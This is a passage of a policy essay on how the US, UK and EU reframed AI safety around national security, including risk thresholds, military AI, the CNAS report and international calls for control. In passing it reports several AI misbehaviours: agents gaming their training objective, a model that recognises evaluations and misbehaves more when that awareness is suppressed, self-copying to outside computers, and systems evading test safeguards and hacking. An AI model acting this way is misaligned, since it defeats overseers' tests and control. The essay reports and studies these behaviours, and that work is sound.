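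Politics also explains some of the pattern. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, told the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. It also told agencies to buy only from developers whose models were free of "top-down ideological bias". Neither instruction has much to do with foreign enemies. Trump's officials already disliked this kind of work, and the only bias they still cared about was left-wing bias. In Britain, Kyle announced the new name three days after Vice President JD Vance had mocked worries about AI safety at a summit in Paris, so he may have partly wanted to please Washington. The documents show that governments dropped bias as a priority when they put security first, but they can't show that the focus on security caused the change.

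### How engineers set a limit for nuclear power

A government can also change how much risk it will accept from the dangers it still attends to. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that this is happening with military AI. They think AI developers use talk of an arms race to justify systems that would fail the tests applied in any other dangerous industry.

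Their argument depends on a risk threshold, the level above which a risk is no longer acceptable and somebody must act. They take their model from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima and later worked on commercial reactors. Starr, who thought President Truman had been right to use the bomb, devised the first formal methods for analysing the risks of nuclear technology. In his approach, engineers estimate how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. The public's representatives then decide whether the benefits are worth the risk, taking account of what people value and fear. Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should only make the estimate, and that letting experts make the decision as well was a sign of autocracy.

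Starr also saw that harm can be counted in more than one way. An official who adds up losses will treat one person disabled for a year as equal to 365 people disabled for a day each. Someone who puts the individual first will think the year is far worse, because each further day harms the victim more than the last. If the first day counts as one unit of harm, the second as two, and so on, one person's year comes to 66,795 units, which is 183 times the total of 365 units for 365 people's single days. Starr believed that democracies mix the two methods. Dictatorships and armies lean towards counting totals, because they care most about preserving the regime.

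For nuclear power, Starr proposed that nobody's yearly risk of death should exceed about 10⁻⁴, or 100 deaths a year per million people, which is roughly the risk of ordinary life. He said designers should aim for 10⁻⁸. Khlaaf and Myers West quote this lower figure as 0.1 deaths a year per million, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 per million. The exponent is probably right, because in the same quotation Starr describes the target as a hundredth of the risk from natural hazards. Risk analysts of his time commonly assumed that those hazards kill about one person in a million each year, and a hundredth of that is 10⁻⁸.

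Khlaaf and Myers West write that Americans settled such limits through broad democratic deliberation, even during the Cold War. The record supports this only in part. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its final safety goals in 1986, almost thirty years after the country's first full-scale nuclear power station opened. There was no public deliberation about the bomb, and a few scientists judged in secret whether the first test might set fire to the atmosphere. The good precedent is civilian nuclear power, since the secret wartime decision is an example of what Khlaaf and Myers West fear.

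### Old words with new meanings

Nobody has agreed on comparable limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies and "AI safety" organisations have set their own standards instead, and have changed the meaning of terms they borrowed from safety engineering. They call this "safety revisionism".

Engineers call a system safe if it will not cause unacceptable harm in a particular use, whereas AI companies often call a model safe if it follows human intentions or lacks dangerous abilities, whatever its use. In cybersecurity, red-teaming means staging an attack on an organisation to see whether it notices and responds, but in AI it has come to mean trying to get harmful answers out of a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system stays within a limit already set, but Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to help set that limit.

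Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable before engineers can prove that a system is safe enough. Suppose a chemical tank would overheat and explode once a year without a safety valve, and the public will accept one explosion in 5,000 years. The valve may then fail at most once in 5,000 times, or 0.02 percent of the time. That requires the third of the four reliability levels engineers use for such equipment, and they have to prove in the safety case that the valve meets it. When an AI company reports that its model refused 99 percent of dangerous requests, the figure can't show that the model is safe enough, because nobody has decided whether 99 percent is sufficient.

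In Paris, Vance said the AI future would be won by building things, such as "reliable power plants", not by "hand-wringing about safety". Khlaaf and Myers West reply that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering. They think the new meaning of "safety" made the word easy to mock.

Khlaaf and Myers West are most worried about the use of AI in war. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima, set up to work out how to evaluate generative AI for defence, tested general capabilities, and its successor is tasked with "rapid user-centric experimentation". Aviation authorities certify a particular design for a particular kind of flying. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI models should also be tested on the specific task, because a model's score on general puzzles is a poor guide to whether it can choose targets. They report that the Israeli army used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted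 calls in Gaza, although such models handle Arabic poorly. The results may then feed into other systems that recommend targets, and the errors accumulate. If three systems in a row are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in only 73 percent of cases.

Haste also creates new weaknesses for an enemy to exploit, because commercial models learn from data that outsiders can tamper with. A country that lowers its standards to stay ahead of China could end up with weapons that China can sabotage. Low military standards might then spread to civilian systems such as policing and energy, because military and civilian standards influence each other.

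The Pentagon has since given Khlaaf and Myers West an example. Its AI strategy of January 2026 accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) quotes it. That is a decision about acceptable risk, stated without a number. But the department answers to an elected president and to Congress, so this is not a case of technologists taking over. In the quarrel over autonomous weapons that became public the next month, the company wanted a stricter limit than the government did. Khlaaf and Myers West, by contrast, tend to assume that public authorities would raise the standard if companies got out of the way.

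They are also unfair to some of the people they criticise. Like them, Max Tegmark uses nuclear reactors as his example, and he wants developers to prove that an AGI meets a numerical limit. Their claim that AI models cannot solve problems unlike those in their training data is hard to maintain after the mathematical results of 2026, although mistakes on a battlefield have worse consequences than mistakes in an exam.

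Even the danger they dismiss as speculative looks serious by their own method. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade comes to about 1 percent a year for each person, which is 100 times Starr's upper limit and a million times his design target. If Hubinger's estimate is 100 times too high, the risk is still at the upper limit. Nobody can calculate this risk the way engineers calculate the chance that a valve will fail, but regulators do not let a company run a reactor unless it can show that the risk is below the limit.

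### The exemption in European law

In the European Union, calling an AI system a security tool can determine which law applies to it. The EU's AI Act requires people who sell or use risky AI systems to take precautions such as checking them for discrimination and keeping a human in charge. Article 2(3) exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a government agency or a private company operates them. The Act therefore covers a face-recognition system that a firm sells to both the police and an intelligence service, but not one it builds for the intelligence service alone.

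The EU AI Act's national-security exemption covers both bias and loss of control, so it does not favour one kind of risk over the other. It also has little to do with the race with China. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and lawmakers would probably have written a similar exemption if nobody had ever called AI a weapon. But the exemption gives governments more reason to label AI a security matter, because the more of it they treat that way, the more they can put outside the Act.

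### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

The AI Now Institute and other critics say that talk of extinction and of China draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about extinction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, while others read about immediate problems such as bias, or about the benefits of AI. The researchers then measured how much people worried about each kind of risk.

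The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more than extinction did. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, since participants read only a few headlines in a survey. The experiments also did not test whether talk of a Chinese threat distracts people, because the headlines were about extinction.

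They also did not test governments, which have to choose between risks. A person can easily worry about two risks at once, but an institute that moves 20 of its 100 researchers from discrimination to fraud has 20 fewer working on discrimination, however much everyone still cares about it. Ministers also have limited time in parliament, and may ignore what voters worry about most if they want to please an ally or a newspaper.

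Kyle wrote in his letter that dropping bias brought the institute "into line with public expectations" of such a body, but the people Hoes and Gilardi surveyed were more worried about harms such as bias than about catastrophe. Kyle offered no evidence of what the public expected, though people may worry about bias and still expect a different office to deal with it.

The British record also suggests that concern about extinction did not displace concern about bias. Sunak's government took extinction seriously enough to hold a summit on extreme risks, and it gave the institute a remit that covered both bias and loss of control. Labour ministers dropped bias only when they rebuilt the remit around crime and national security.

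### What security framing gained

The first argument for security framing is that it helps safety institutes survive. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and he could have closed the American institute too. A body that tests for biological weapons is easier to defend to Republicans than one that protects individual rights. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reproduces a statement that welcomes CAISI as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". CAISI kept its voluntary agreements with developers to get access to their models, and it works with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies, which hold secrets that a civilian laboratory would lack.

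Security framing seems to have had less effect on funding in Britain. Sunak's government boasted that it was spending more on the safety of advanced AI than any other country when the institute still had "safety" in its name.

Security analysts have begun to treat misalignment as a defence problem. *Off Target*, published in March 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains why a commander should worry about it. Improving an unreliable weapon usually makes it more reliable, but improving a misaligned one may make it worse, because a targeting system that has learned to aim at the wrong things will hit them more often once it is more capable.

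An AI system that has learned the wrong behavior may also pass every test before it is used. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead, and they could see the mistake only when they moved the coin. In another, people trained a robot arm to grasp objects by judging its attempts through a camera. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it looked as if it was grasping. In war, many situations will differ from those tested, and an enemy will try to create more of them.

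Some models can also detect when they are being tested. In some evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, up from less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. The usual training may also be unsuitable for armies, because companies teach models to be honest and harmless, while a military model may have to keep secrets, deceive an enemy or help to kill people, but only with authorisation.

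CNAS therefore recommends that defence agencies run exercises that assume a model is working against its operators, to test whether their controls would catch it. It also wants them to buy from at least two independent developers, so that one flawed model is not used everywhere. It is particularly worried about models that can copy themselves to outside computers and models that help build their successors, because people might be unable to undo a failure in either case, which is very close to what Tegmark and Hubinger fear.

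Officials have taken some steps in this direction. The Action Plan recommended investing in research to make AI easier to understand and control. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop standard ways of assessing AI models and to set up a senior committee on advanced AI. It also requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before buying them. So the strongest version of the effect claim, that security officials cannot see a danger without an enemy, is false.

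But CNAS also urged CAISI to add alignment to its areas of focus, which implies that the centre had still not done so nine months after Lutnick's announcement. CNAS is a think tank, so its recommendations do not show what officials do. Its paper was funded by Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also funds much AI safety research, so it is weaker evidence that defence analysts reached these views on their own.

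A commander's interest in alignment is also narrower than the public's. The Pentagon wants a system that does what its operators intend, and a surveillance system could meet that standard while spying on millions of innocent people. If governments work on loss of control because generals need reliable weapons, the work will help everyone, but bias and privacy problems will get attention only where they interfere with a mission.

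### The accord and the Force

The White House extended its attention to the companies themselves on 29 September 2026, when Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

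An auditor inside a company could in principle look for the failures that CAISI's list leaves out, such as agents that escape from a test. That makes the accord more promising on loss of control than anything Washington had done in 2025. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. A director of national intelligence spends most of his time on foreign threats, and Clayton may bring that focus to the new job. But he also has access to technical staff and secret information that a civilian regulator would need years to acquire, and a single appointment is weak evidence.

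### A call for control from other governments

A week before the accord, leaders of countries mostly outside the contest issued a joint statement centred on loss of control. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites AI systems that had recently got around the safeguards in their tests and exploited vulnerabilities. It says AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

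The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents and make sure poorer regions also have the expertise to test models. They also ask UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. This proposal comes closer than the American or British documents to the thresholds that Khlaaf and Myers West want elected governments to set. But the leaders do not define the thresholds, and their statement is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out.

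The 22 leaders who had endorsed it at the launch included those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France had not. It is easy to call for control of an industry that is mostly in other countries, so the endorsements are weak evidence of what these governments would do if they had a company like OpenAI.

Not all the absent governments objected to the idea. At the UN Security Council two days later, the British and French foreign ministers called for public oversight and an international framework, and China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Only the United States opposed a global regulator outright. Trump had told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist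 scheme" to control AI, and said, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

None of the leaders' main demands concerns bias or discrimination. This is evidence against blaming rivalry with China for every concern they have dropped, because most of these governments are not trying to beat China to AGI. The summer's hacking incidents probably influenced their priorities more. An AI agent breaking into a company is an obvious emergency, whereas the harm from a biased model is spread across thousands of separate decisions and nobody adds it up.

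Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for Tegmark's Future of Life Institute welcomed the leaders' calls but said the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions. *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents.
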